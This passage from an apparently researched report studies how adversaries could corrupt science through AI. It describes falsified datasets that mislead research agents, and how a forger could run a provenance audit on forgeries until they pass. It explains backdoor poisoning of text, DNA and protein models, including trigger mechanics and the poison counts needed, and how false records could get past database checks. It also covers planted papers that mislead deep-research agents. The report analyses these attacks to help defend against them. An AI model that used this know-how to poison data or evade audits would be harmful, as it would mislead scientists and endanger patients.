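Success varied about as much by topic. The false data on motivation succeeded fully in 62 of 90 runs, and the false data on self-driving cars in 32 of 90. Gyevnár and colleagues point out that some prompts on self-driving cars and birth rates, the two most resistant topics, themselves encourage doubt about how people compare or interpret the data. Research on AI and motivation is new and its results conflict, so a model has fewer settled findings to compare with the false data. These explanations are plausible. The researchers also found that the number of competing datasets did not explain the differences, but the quality of the forgeries might, since each topic had its own and some may have been better than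 others.

Asking for a critical study reduced how often agents downloaded the false dataset but had no clear effect on how often they flagged a problem. Agents downloaded the dataset in 136 of 150 runs with the shortest prompt and in 115 with the critical prompt. They flagged a problem in 5 runs with the shortest prompt, 13 with the middle prompt and 9 with the critical prompt, and differences that small could easily be chance.

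Gyevnár and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent resistance came from agents never downloading the false dataset. A one-word search such as "fertility" returned so many results that it buried the dataset, and a very specific search excluded it. A long, theoretical question presumably leads to more of these very specific searches.

On their figures, fewer downloads probably explain less than half of the drop in false conclusions. Between the shortest prompt and the critical one, downloads fell by 21 and false conclusions by 52. Under the shortest prompt, 68 per cent of downloads led to a false conclusion, so the 21 missing downloads would account for about 14 of the 52. The other 38 or so were avoided after the agent had downloaded the file. In such cases the agent might set the data aside because nobody had peer-reviewed them, or because they were too few or of the wrong kind to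 show cause and effect.

These are good scientific reasons, but none of them involves suspecting a forgery. They protect against false data only when the data are also weak evidence. A forger who knew that agents reason this way could report a larger sample and a better study design without recruiting anyone.

### The persona and the audit

The researchers then tested two defences that a scientist can give an agent as written instructions. The "scientist persona" tells the agent to be intellectually honest, statistically rigorous and critical. The provenance audit adds five checks: the agent looks for credible papers that use the dataset, considers signs of popularity such as stars and downloads, looks for statistical anomalies, compares the data with other datasets on the subject, and asks whether someone may have manipulated the data on purpose. It then combines the answers into one score.

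This took another 450 runs, 150 for each defence and 150 with neither, all with the shortest prompts.

| Outcome, out of 150 runs | No defence | Persona | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used the false dataset | 129 | 121 | 60 |
| False results appeared in the statistics or conclusion, with or without a caveat | 116 | 83 | 13 |
| Agent flagged a problem | 12 | 46 | 116 |

Under the persona, the agents still reported false results without any caveat in 25 runs (16.67 per cent). They used the data almost as often as before and became doubtful only when they wrote the conclusion. They flagged a problem in 46 runs but identified manipulation in only 21 of those.

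Under the audit, no run ended in full success. Agents flagged a problem in 116 runs (77.33 per cent) and identified manipulation in 88 of them. The audit worked earlier in the process, by stopping agents from using the data once they had it, but they still used the false dataset in 60 runs, and in 13 its results appeared with a caveat or a partial warning. A careful reader would heed the warning, but another agent that collects only the numbers from published papers might not.

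Inconsistency with other datasets had by far the most weight in the agents' final ratings, followed by statistical anomalies such as impossible values. The odds ratio, which is the factor by which a worse score multiplied the odds of a high-risk rating, was about 648 for inconsistency with other datasets and 145 for anomalies, against 33 for supporting papers and 30 for popularity. Ratios that large usually mean that one score almost determines the rating, so their order is more informative than their sizes. The ratios measure how much each check influenced the agents' ratings, which is not quite the same as how well it separates false data from genuine data.

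The three agents often disagreed about the same dataset. Counting a dataset as flagged if any of them flagged it raised detection from about 31 to 72 per cent under the persona and from 77 to 96 per cent under the audit. A laboratory could therefore detect more false datasets by having agents from different companies audit its data.

It would also get more false alarms. In 3 of the 150 audited runs (2%), the agent advised against a genuine dataset because the data contained oddities. Forged datasets are presumably rare. If one dataset in a thousand were false, an audit with these error rates would flag about 26 genuine datasets for every false one it caught. Somebody would have to check them all, and people tend to stop checking when they keep finding nothing.

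### What zero in 150 allows

The true success rate could be above zero even though none of the 150 runs succeeded. If the rate were 2 per cent and the runs were independent, the chance of no successes would be 0.98 to the power of 150, or about 5 per cent. The Wilson interval, which Gyevnár and colleagues use for their other percentages, gives a slightly higher upper limit of 2.5 per cent. With zero successes in n runs, that limit is z²/(n + z²), where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence.

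But the runs were not independent, because they used only ten falsified datasets, two for each topic, and each went through the audit fifteen times. A dataset with an impossible value is likely to fail all fifteen times for the same reason. Counted by dataset, the result is no successes in ten. If 26 per cent of forgeries of this general quality could beat the audit, the chance that none of ten could is 0.74 to the power of 10, again about 5 per cent. So the experiment cannot rule out that as many as a quarter of such forgeries would pass.

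Both limits also assume that the judge scored every run correctly. On a second sample of 45 runs, its agreement with the human scorer was slightly lower (kappa = 0.76). One or two scoring mistakes would hardly change the finding that the audit works far better than the persona, but they could mean that the figure reported as zero is actually higher.

### A forger who can study the audit

The forger in the experiment did not try to pass the audit. The audit's instructions were rightly published for scientists to use, but a state could run the audit on its own forgeries and revise them until they passed. It could also build up the evidence around the dataset, which in the experiment was little more than a text file.

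Signs of popularity are the easiest to fake. People sell GitHub stars, which users give to projects they approve of, in batches of 50 or 100. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) estimated that about 6 million suspected fake stars went to 18,617 projects between July 2019 and December 2024. The paper's detector looks for accounts that give one star and then go quiet, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly star the same projects within a short time. It found 81 per cent of the projects in one known malware campaign. But both patterns arise because sellers have to deliver quickly, so a state that planned years ahead might not produce them.

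Download counts are even harder to interpret, because honest activity distorts them. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), automated software tests, bots and repeated downloads inflate the totals for AI models on Hugging Face, although the totals still track other measures of use quite closely. A sudden rise in downloads is therefore weak evidence of fraud. On three of the four platforms in the experiment, owners can also inflate the count themselves.

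Such numbers could affect which datasets an agent finds as well as which it trusts, because repositories may rank search results by popularity. Gyevnár and colleagues expect forgers to compete for high rankings, as companies do in web searches. An experiment with songs suggests that a small early lead could last. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had populations of AI agents choose among 48 newly made songs, with or without a count of earlier agents' recommendations. The counts shifted choices away from the agents' independent judgement in all 13 models tested. When the most recommended songs also came first in the list, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its own appeal did, in every model.

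People follow crowds too, but in an older experiment of similar design, they drifted back towards the better songs in 15 of 16 groups. The AI populations did so much less reliably. The comparison is loose because the people listened to music, while the models only read lyrics. More capable models were less easily swayed. There is also no correct answer about a song, whereas an agent that opens a dataset and checks its contents has better evidence than a popularity count. The risk is therefore greatest during the search, before the agent has opened anything.

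A forger can also impersonate a reputable source. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as agents searching for products, hotels and academic papers. Every model favoured some websites over others, even when items were matched for quality and position in the list. Agents chose the worse of two items about 68 per cent of the time when it came from a favoured site, but only 2 per cent of the time when it came from a disfavoured one. They also chose an item more often when only its site name and address were changed to those of a favoured site. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) warns that attackers could exploit such preferences by impersonating trusted brands. Neither paper tested data repositories, but agents would probably also favour data from an account that looks like a national laboratory's. An agent could detect the impostor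 by checking for the real laboratory's digital signature, provided the laboratory had signed its data.

### Citations and corroborating data

A bad dataset can collect real supporting papers, so nobody needs to forge them. Forging them seems harder than forging download counts, because journals have reviewers. Two tables of supposed patient records on Kaggle, one on stroke and one on diabetes, give no information about when, where, why or how anyone collected them. Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, found 125 studies that had used them to build models for predicting disease. There was evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice, and 86 review articles cited the models.

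The tables had obvious warning signs. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports that they contained thousands of duplicated patients and almost no missing values, which is very unusual in hospital records. Authors who named a source for the stroke data gave different ones: clinics in Bangladesh, the World Health Organization and the consultancy McKinsey. When Gibson and his colleague Adrian Barnett questioned one paper, its corresponding author replied that 25 other articles had used the same data. By July 2026 journals had retracted seven articles that used the two tables, according to QUT (2026), the Australian university where Gibson and Barnett work.

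Nobody has suggested that an attacker was behind this. Kaggle rewards users whose datasets become popular and universities reward publication, which seems enough to explain it. But a state could use the same process, which Barnett calls "a kind of laundering" because few readers of a review go back to the original data. An agent running the provenance audit on these tables would have found many published papers supporting them. It would have had to rely on the duplicated patients and missing details to reach the right answer, and a state with competent statisticians would not leave thousands of duplicates in.

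The remaining check is comparison with other datasets, which carried the most weight in the agents' ratings. A state could attack it by posting several false datasets that agree with one another, perhaps from different accounts and with different column names. The experiment did not test this, since only one false version for each topic was online at any time. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) hints at what might happen. It gave data-analysis agents false results from their tools while leaving the source tables intact. Agents that ran a fresh check sometimes still adopted the false result, especially when the check was also corrupt.

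How well this would work depends mainly on how much genuine data there is. Three false datasets will look like outliers if twenty laboratories have measured the same thing and their results are easy to find, but they will outnumber a single genuine dataset. A forger who posts an altered copy usually cannot remove the original, so an agent could often find the changes by tracing each copy to its first publisher and comparing the records. This check would not expose invented records for years the original does not cover.

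Every extra forgery also leaves traces. An investigator can learn very little from a false dataset posted by an unknown account, but a cluster of accounts, papers and datasets that all support one another has dates, writing habits and payments the investigator can follow. A state that forged everything the audit looks for would be more likely to deceive the agents, but it would also be easier to detect.

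### Which aims the method would suit

Indirect poisoning is much better suited to influencing policy than to slowing down a particular laboratory, because the attacker cannot choose who downloads the file, and it may reach the state's own scientists first. If officials average ten studies and one has an estimate inflated by half, the average rises by only 5 per cent. If agents working for five of the ten groups find the same false dataset, the average rises by 25 per cent, and the five studies appear to confirm one another. A foreign government might well want to inflame opinion on immigration, policing and discrimination, which were three of the subjects in the experiment.

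The results are a weaker guide to chemistry or medicine, because all five topics concern people and technology in society and all the datasets are tables of numbers. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that models may have firmer knowledge of what is true in the natural sciences, and that forging data there takes more expertise. Such forgeries might also be harder to detect, they add, for the same reason. But a state can hire experts, and a model that has learned a great deal about catalysts in general may still have learned nothing about how one particular mixture of nickel and iron behaves after a hundred hours. If a false table put that mixture near the bottom of the ranking, the catalyst group would probably spend its laboratory time on something else.

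## Poisoned databases behind scientific models

Deleting a false table from a database does not repair a model that has already learned from it. Biologists who use DNA or protein models nearly always adapt a published one to their own problem, and they may never have seen the table. Poisoning the data behind one popular model could therefore affect many laboratories. In *Poison in the Well*, Lohn (2021) gave an early warning of this risk, noting that Russia and China had repeatedly tampered with ordinary software before it reached its users. Lohn expected the same hackers to target shared datasets and models.

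### How altered records create a backdoor

A language model learns by predicting the next item in a sequence. The items, called tokens, are pieces of words in a text model and single letters or short strings of letters in a DNA model. For each token in the training data, the training program takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next and computes a loss of −log p. A confident correct prediction has almost no loss (0.01 when p is 0.99), while a bad one has a large loss (6.9 when p is 0.001). The program then adjusts the model's parameters, θ, in small steps to reduce the average loss. If poisoned records make up a share ε of the data, that average is

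L(θ) = (1 − ε) × L_clean(θ) + ε × L_poison(θ)

where L_clean and L_poison are the average losses on genuine and poisoned records. The program has no way of telling the two apart, so it reduces the loss on both.

Suppose every poisoned record contains the same trigger, followed by the same payload. Early in training, the model gives the payload a very low probability, so each poisoned record has a high loss and pushes the parameters towards predicting the payload. Predicting it only after the trigger lowers that loss with almost no effect on genuine records, whereas predicting it everywhere would make the model worse on them. Training therefore tends to produce a backdoor, which is a rule that applies only when the trigger is present.

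Genuine records weaken the rule only if they also contain the trigger. Suppose the trigger appears in k poisoned records, where the payload always follows it, and in m genuine records, where something else does. The best estimate of the probability that the payload follows the trigger is then k/(k + m). If 250 poisoned records and no genuine ones contain the trigger, the estimate is 100 per cent, whether the dataset holds a million other records or a billion. If 2,250 genuine records also contain it, the estimate is 10 per cent. Real models do more than count, and they need a fair number of examples to learn a rule, but this fraction explains much of what the experiments found.

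Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because they measure average performance on inputs that almost never contain the trigger. If a trigger occurs in one input in a million, a test of 10,000 questions has about a 1 per cent chance of including it, and one wrong answer would change the score by only a hundredth of a percentage point. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares poisoned and clean versions of the same models, trained from scratch. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3 per cent. A tester who suspected a backdoor would have to guess the trigger, and if it were a DNA sequence of 20 letters, there would be about a trillion possibilities.

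### Whether the number or the share of poisoned records matters

Researchers used to describe poisoning by its share of the training data, which made large models look fairly safe, since even 0.1% of a 260-billion-token dataset is 260 million tokens, a lot of text to plant unnoticed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs that much. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models more data, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents designed to make the models write nonsense after the trigger.

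The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, a drop of about twentyfold that hardly affected the result. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training that adapts a model to a task. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

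*SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar result from 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49 per cent of the data, and backdoors became common from about 1,000. The genuine examples taught the model not to produce the payload when the trigger was absent. With too few of them, the payload also appeared without the trigger.

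The number needed depends on the behaviour, though, and 250 is probably near the low end. Hu and colleagues tried to make an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of a 100-billion-token collection of web text, trained models on it, and then trained them further on clean data to follow instructions and use tools. In one version, the trigger was ordinary text that a user's own request might contain. The 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of prompts, compared with 51.9 per cent for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1 per cent for a 0.6-billion-parameter one. These figures look high because each prompt was tried 32 times. If every attempt had the same chance, 92.7 per cent would correspond to about 8 per cent per attempt.

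A rare string that the attacker would have to place in front of the agent had a much lower success rate, 10.5 per cent for the largest model. In a single series of runs with this string, success fell from 20 to 1.4 per cent when the researchers cut the poison to 2,500 documents, still ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. Running a command is harder to learn than writing nonsense, and Souly and colleagues tested their models before any further training, which could weaken a backdoor. They did find that more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Hu and colleagues always used the same amount of text, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the text.

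Ordinary text has worked as a trigger, which makes the chemical-identifier backdoor that Chaturvedi and colleagues imagined more plausible. But a compound that thousands of scientists study also appears in thousands of genuine records, and each one increases m and lowers the fraction k/(k + m), so the most exposed subjects are probably those that few people have written about.

The poisoned share of the training data does matter when the aim is to make a model worse in general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) compared poisoned and clean models by their perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss and can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. The relative rise in perplexity followed Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a depend on the model and how long it trains. In a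 smooth, well-behaved problem, a would be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. This is because a small share of poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and near a minimum the loss rises with the square of that distance.

Their training runs gave exponents that were not whole numbers. They explain this with a simplified regression model in which rare examples carry much of the information, and q describes how quickly examples become rarer as they get more extreme. The exponent is q/(q + 2) when the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and 2 − 2/q when examples are plentiful. If q is 3, cutting the poison tenfold reduces the damage about 4-fold in the first case and about 22-fold in the second. In both cases clean data dilute the damage, so a state that wanted to make a rival's model generally worse would need more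 poison as the dataset grew. Ordinary tests would also show the decline.

Medical misinformation seems to fall somewhere between these cases. In January 2025 Eric Oermann and colleagues at the New York hospital system NYU Langone published a study in Nature Medicine. According to NYU Langone, they simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text, and found that corrupting as little as 0.001 per cent of the training data with false medical text significantly increased the risk of harm. Widely used benchmarks did not reveal which models were poisoned. That 0.001 per cent is about six times the share of training data that 250 documents made up for the 13-billion-parameter models, but less than a third of their share for the smallest models.

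A question about the medical topic can bring out the misinformation without a secret trigger. The model also learns from true articles about a treatment, so the balance of true and false articles on that topic may matter more than the number of false articles or their share of the whole dataset. If so, a rarely discussed drug would be much easier to misrepresent than aspirin. The hospital's account does not give the size of the increase in harm, so 0.001 per cent is a poor guide to how many patients would be affected. The team also built a program that checks a model's answers against known medical relationships. It caught 91.9 per cent of the malicious content in a simulation, but its usefulness would also depend on how often it rejected correct answers.

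### The $60 estimate and what has changed

Poisoned records have an effect only if they get into the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how cheap that could be. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. Some of the domain names have expired, so anyone can buy them and put up different pictures. The researchers calculated that about $60 would have been enough to control 0.01 per cent of either of two datasets, one with about 400 million images and one with about 700 million. For the smaller one, that is roughly 40,000 images.

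The researchers tested the attack on a private copy of the smaller dataset, so they poisoned no public data. They replaced 1,000 of the copy's images, or 0.00025 per cent, and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time.

The price is now out of date. Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of the ten datasets they studied, and six of the datasets adopted integrity checks. Such a check computes a short fingerprint, called a cryptographic hash, from each downloaded file and compares it with the one recorded when the dataset was made. This catches a picture that somebody has swapped since then, but not one that was false from the start. Three large datasets that came out after the researchers first released their findings had no such fingerprints.

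The $60 also bought control of a share of the data, at a time when researchers thought an attack's success depended on that share. If a few hundred documents are enough for some backdoors, the cost of buying domain names matters less than whether the documents survive the developer's filtering. Hu and colleagues cite 2026 work by Graf and others, who found that poisoned text can enter realistic systems for collecting web pages.

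The 2023 researchers also looked for signs that anyone had already used their method. They searched two image datasets for websites that had changed both owner and pictures, and found one, which served only advertisements. The search ended in 2022 and covered only images, so it is weak evidence about the text and biological data that scientific models learn from today.

### Backdoors in DNA models

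Models trained on DNA help researchers design new sequences and predict which genetic changes cause disease. Most of their training data come from public databases that laboratories around the world contribute to. A fake sequence is harder to notice than a nonsensical paragraph, because nobody can tell by reading a string of A, C, G and T whether it came from a real organism.

In March 2026, Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares published *Poisoning the Genome*, which tested backdoors in two kinds of DNA model. One was a 100-million-parameter version of Evo 2, which reads DNA one letter at a time. The other was an 800-million-parameter model from the GENERator family, which reads DNA in blocks of six letters. The researchers trained both from scratch and tried three triggers on each.

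Five of the six combinations produced a working backdoor. None of the five showed any effect until poisoned examples made up about 0.35 per cent of the data the model had trained on so far. They passed 80 per cent activation at shares between roughly 0.55 and 0.8 per cent. After the trigger, Evo 2's perplexity fell from just over 3, equivalent to a choice among about three letters, to about 1.01, which is near certainty about the next letter. On DNA without the trigger, the poisoned models did as well as the clean ones.

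Most of the payloads were repetitive sequences that a biologist would probably recognise immediately as unnatural, and Koilakos and colleagues describe the simplest ones as an easier test. The experiment therefore shows that a DNA model can learn a hidden association, but not that it can learn to make a subtle and believable scientific mistake. Most of the poison also appeared towards the end of training, when less clean data remained to dilute it, so the researchers treat their thresholds as lower bounds.

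The study also leaves open whether poisoning a DNA model depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data. The researchers did not vary the amount of clean data while holding the poison fixed, which Souly and colleagues did for text. The difference greatly affects how feasible the attack is. One per cent of the examples in the Evo 2 run is about 29,000 stretches of DNA, or 240 million letters. The full collection the researchers drew on contains about 1.3 trillion letters. If a model trained on all of it needed the same share of poison, the attacker would have to plant 13 billion letters. If it needed the same number of examples, 29,000 would still be enough.

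### Why one trigger failed

The trigger that failed did so only in GENERator, where it consisted of two six-letter blocks. The pair was rare, but the final block appeared about 31 million times, making it the third most common in the training set. The training data contained about 27,000 poisoned examples of the pair. By the same k/(k + m) estimate, a model that predicted from the final block alone would give the payload a probability of about 0.09 per cent. The poisoned model gave the start of the payload a probability of about 0.2 per cent, hardly more than the clean model's 0.14. For the two triggers that worked, the typical probability was above 99 per cent.

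Koilakos and colleagues checked whether the model depended on the final block by replacing each block in turn and measuring how much the prediction changed. Replacing the final block changed it 2.8 times as much as replacing the block before it. The model used the rare block so little that it could not easily learn an exception for the pair, and the 31 million ordinary appearances outweighed the poisoned data.

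This explanation is convincing for GENERator, but a common final token cannot be enough by itself to stop a backdoor. Evo 2 reads single letters, so every trigger ends in one of four very common tokens, yet all three triggers worked, including a slightly longer version of the one that failed in GENERator. A model that reads single letters presumably has to use many earlier letters to predict anything useful. A defender who screens a database for likely triggers would therefore have to repeat the work for each way of dividing sequences into tokens.

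When the researchers changed one letter of a trigger, four of the backdoors still activated between 26 and 86 per cent of the time. They warn that natural variation in a patient's DNA could therefore activate a backdoor. Responding to inexact triggers would also make a backdoor easier to notice, because more ordinary inputs would activate it.

Fine-tuning needed far fewer poisoned examples. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on 50,000 stretches of DNA around genetic changes listed in ClinVar, a public database that doctors consult. The backdoor activated 11.8 per cent of the time with 860 poisoned examples and 76 per cent of the time with 1,720. It never activated on DNA chosen to lack the trigger. An attacker who targets fine-tuning has a smaller dataset to corrupt but must know or guess which records a particular laboratory will use.

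### Corrupted labels in a BRCA1 classifier

An attacker can also mislabel the DNA in a database without changing the sequence itself. Certain changes in the BRCA1 gene greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and predictions about individual changes help doctors and patients decide on preventive surgery. Koilakos and colleagues used 3,644 single-letter changes whose effects an earlier laboratory experiment had measured. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish the 823 changes that disable the gene's protein from the 2,821 that do not. Then they reversed the labels for one region of the gene, so that harmful changes were labeled harmless and vice versa.

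They measured the damage with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful change a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. In the affected region, AUROC fell from 0.849 to 0.415, which means the classifier ranked more than half of such pairs the wrong way round. In a second region, where the labels were still correct, it fell only from 0.849 to 0.791.

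This result required reversing all 1,736 labels in the region, or 48 per cent of all the labels in the dataset. Reversing a tenth of the region's labels lowered its AUROC only to 0.826, and reversing 40 per cent lowered it to 0.793. The share of reversed labels clearly matters here, because true and false labels describe similar changes in the same region and compete directly.

The classifier's results look more like confusion than the "confidently wrong guidance" that Koilakos and colleagues say a doctor relying on it would receive. Completely reversed rankings would have given a score of 0.151, which is 1 minus 0.849. The risk scores for the affected region also gathered around 0.3 to 0.4, where a confident classifier would have put them near 0 or 1. Confusion could still hurt patients, since the classifier no longer flagged dangerous changes for a closer look.

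A laboratory using the corrupted data would also see a different AUROC, because the researchers calculated theirs from the correct labels, which the laboratory would not have. The same classifier would score 0.585 in that region when measured against the reversed labels, again by subtraction from 1. That score is low enough to raise questions if the laboratory tested the region separately and knew what a good classifier could achieve.

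### Backdoors in protein models

Seven months after the DNA study, *Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval* (Koilakos, Provatas and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to models that generate new protein sequences. The researchers trained two models of about 300 million parameters on records from UniRef50, a public collection of protein sequences. Across 24 poisoned runs, they varied the trigger, the payload and the schedule for adding the poison. By the end of training, every poisoned model reproduced at least nine-tenths of the payload in 94 per cent or more of attempts. Without the trigger, the models behaved almost exactly like clean ones.

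On the even schedule, 1 per cent of training examples were poisoned throughout. Backdoors began to work in most attempts after about 5,000 to 12,500 poisoned examples. On the rising schedule, poisoned examples were very rare at first and became more frequent, ending at 0.1 per cent of all examples. One backdoor worked in 51 per cent of attempts after only 200 poisoned examples, and the rest worked in more than half of attempts by 1,000.

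Timing probably explains much of the difference. On the even schedule, a model reached its 5,000th poisoned example after about 4 per cent of its training, when it had learned little about proteins. On the rising schedule, it reached its 200th after about 13 per cent. By then it had processed three times as much data and could presumably learn a new pattern faster, an explanation that Koilakos and colleagues also give. So 200 is not the number of records that would poison a real model. An attacker's records would probably be scattered throughout the training data, and neither schedule tested the effect of 200 examples spread out that way.

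### One added record in a protein-design system

The researchers also poisoned a retrieval corpus, which requires no training. They used ProDVa, a program that designs proteins from written requests. It searches 712,248 records for the 16 whose descriptions are most similar to the request, then builds a new protein partly from fragments of the proteins in those records. An added record can influence the design only if it is among the 16. The researchers tested 100 requests, each written once in the database's standard description template and once in ordinary words.

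| Added records | Requests that retrieved one: template wording | Requests that retrieved one: ordinary wording |
|---|---|---|
| One, with an unrelated description | 0% | Not reported |
| One, with a description matching the request | 58% | 97% |
| One, with the same meaning in different words | 21% | Not reported |
| 1,500, written without knowing the requests | 14% | 60% |

Template wording offered some protection because hundreds of thousands of genuine descriptions also used it and closely matched the request, which made the added record harder to retrieve. Koilakos and colleagues also found that an added record was easier to retrieve from a smaller database. A laboratory with a small private collection would therefore be more exposed if an intruder could add to it, although the laboratory could also check its records more easily.

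The retrieval rates in the table, 58 and 97 per cent, overstate how often the attack achieves its aim, because retrieval did not always change the design. When the matching record was among the 16, the program produced a different protein in 62 per cent of cases. In 19 to 21 per cent of cases, the new protein contained a recognisable version of the domain (a distinct section of a protein) that the researchers had planted. Multiplying this 19 to 21 per cent by the retrieval rates suggests that the planted domain would appear in about 11 per cent of designs for template requests and 20 per cent for ordinary ones.

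These results also assume that the attacker knows the request before adding the record. A spy inside a company might know it, but someone contributing to a public database normally would not. The 1,500 general-purpose records better represent an outsider's attack, and they would place the domain in about 16 per cent of designs when requests are in ordinary words.

All the DNA and protein results are computational. The researchers did not synthesise any of the designed proteins, and they identified the planted domain by its similarity to known sequences, so they do not know whether the altered proteins would fold properly or do anything in a cell. A scientist who ordered such a protein might find that it did not work, which would waste time and money but is common in protein design.

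### Getting false records past a database's checks

The experiments added poisoned records directly to the training data or the retrieval corpus. A real attacker would first have to get the records accepted by a public database and keep them there, and a developer would then have to select them. Koilakos and colleagues responsibly submitted nothing to public databases, so an attacker's chance of succeeding at these steps remains unknown.

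False sequences could plausibly get in. Koilakos and colleagues argue in the DNA study that the big databases' submission systems were designed to handle large volumes from many contributors, with less thought for deliberate deception. They cite a search published in 2020 by Steinegger and Salzberg, who found more than 2 million contaminated entries in GenBank, the main American DNA database. Checks for honest mistakes had evidently missed many of them. But contamination is mostly accidental and scattered, whereas a backdoor needs many records with the same trigger and payload. An investigator could search for that repetition once somebody suspected a problem.

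Even if a database accepts poisoned records, many of them might never reach a model. UniRef50 groups proteins whose sequences are at least half identical and keeps one representative of each group. An altered copy of a known protein would often join the original's group and disappear from the version that developers use. In the protein experiment, the altered records were added after this step, so the experiment did not measure how many would have survived it.

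Developers also train on only part of the available data. The Evo 2 experiment used about 1.8 per cent of the collection it drew from. If a developer sampled another database at that rate, an attacker who wanted 200 poisoned records in the training data would need to place about 11,000 in the database. Anyone submitting that many under false pretences would need a believable laboratory and probably a history of genuine submissions. A state could arrange both by recruiting somebody at a real institute, though each extra submission would leave another trace.

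Breaking into a database and editing existing records, as the REDCap intruders could have done, would avoid the submission checks. But popular biological databases publish dated releases and laboratories keep their own copies, so anyone who compared an old release with a new one would find the unexplained changes. Similarly, a laboratory can check a downloaded copy of the BRCA1 labels against the original experimenters' published results. Fine-tuning sets and private retrieval collections are probably easier targets, because a thousand or so records can be enough and there may be no older copy outside the laboratory to compare them with.

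A backdoor affects only people whose inputs contain the trigger or something close to it, whereas false measurements can also mislead the attacker's own scientists. A state could choose a trigger that its rival's researchers were likely to use and its own were not. To do that reliably, it would have to know a lot about what both groups were working on, and tell its own scientists which inputs to avoid if their work began to overlap.

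## Manipulating the answers that scientists get from AI systems

An AI system can give a scientist false answers even if its training was sound and nobody has falsified the datasets it analyses. Suppose the catalyst group asks its assistant whether nickel catalysts survive long use. The assistant might find a planted paper, get false results from a search tool, or run on a model whose supplier answers to a foreign government. An attacker would need a different kind of access in each case, and the group would be more likely to notice some manipulations than others.

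### False papers that AI systems repeat

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to show her students where chatbots get their information. She made up a university and an author, posted preprints (papers that have not gone through peer review) and mentioned the condition in a few blogs, as she explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Chatbots described the condition as real, even though she wrote in the preprints that the patients did not exist and thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", according to Smithsonian Magazine. A peer-reviewed article also cited the work as if the condition were real.

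She did this without privileged access to any chatbot or a mass campaign. But an invented name makes forgery easier because no genuine article contradicts it. When she described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and reached bixonimania only after she had ruled those out. A false claim about a well-known nickel catalyst would likewise have to compete with a large genuine literature.

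*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often one false document changes the conclusion of a "deep research" agent, which searches many times and then writes a long report. For each of 100 tasks, the researchers chose a false conclusion, generated documents supporting it, and added them to the collection that the agents searched. The experiment therefore did not test whether an attacker could get a document onto the web and into the search results.

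Without the false documents, no report endorsed the false conclusion. With one, an average of 54.7 per cent of reports did, across six combinations of agent and model. With two to five, the average never exceeded 61 per cent, so a state that could get these agents to read one false document would gain little by adding more. Google's commercial agent, Gemini Deep Research, was misled less often by one document (27 per cent of reports) but adopted the false conclusion in 54 per cent of reports when given three.

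False documents that looked like scientific papers succeeded most often, 61 per cent of the time, compared with 37.5 per cent for social media posts. Timing mattered even more, as documents that arrived just before the agent wrote its report succeeded 85.5 per cent of the time, against 40.5 per cent for those present from the start. Apparently, an agent that continues its research after seeing a false document may find something that contradicts or displaces it.

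Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five AI models with web search had all judged false when asked to check them. The agents therefore failed mostly because they did not check. The experiment also excluded any falsehood subtle enough to fool those five models, which is the kind a state with competent chemists would try to write.

The tasks were general research questions, including one about China's financial industry, so the percentages may not hold for chemistry. A scientist would see an ordinary report citing what looks like an ordinary paper. The deception fails if the reader looks up the institution, asks for the underlying data or knows the field well enough to doubt the result. Checking the finished reports with a second agent, which searched the same corrupted collection as the first, helped unevenly and left the false conclusion in 20 to 58 per cent of reports, depending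 on the model.

Medicine has more direct tests. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists several studies in which researchers misled medical AI systems by corrupting the sources they retrieve. However, *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) points out that many attacks of this kind paste the expected question into the false document so that the system will retrieve it, and spam filters easily detect this.

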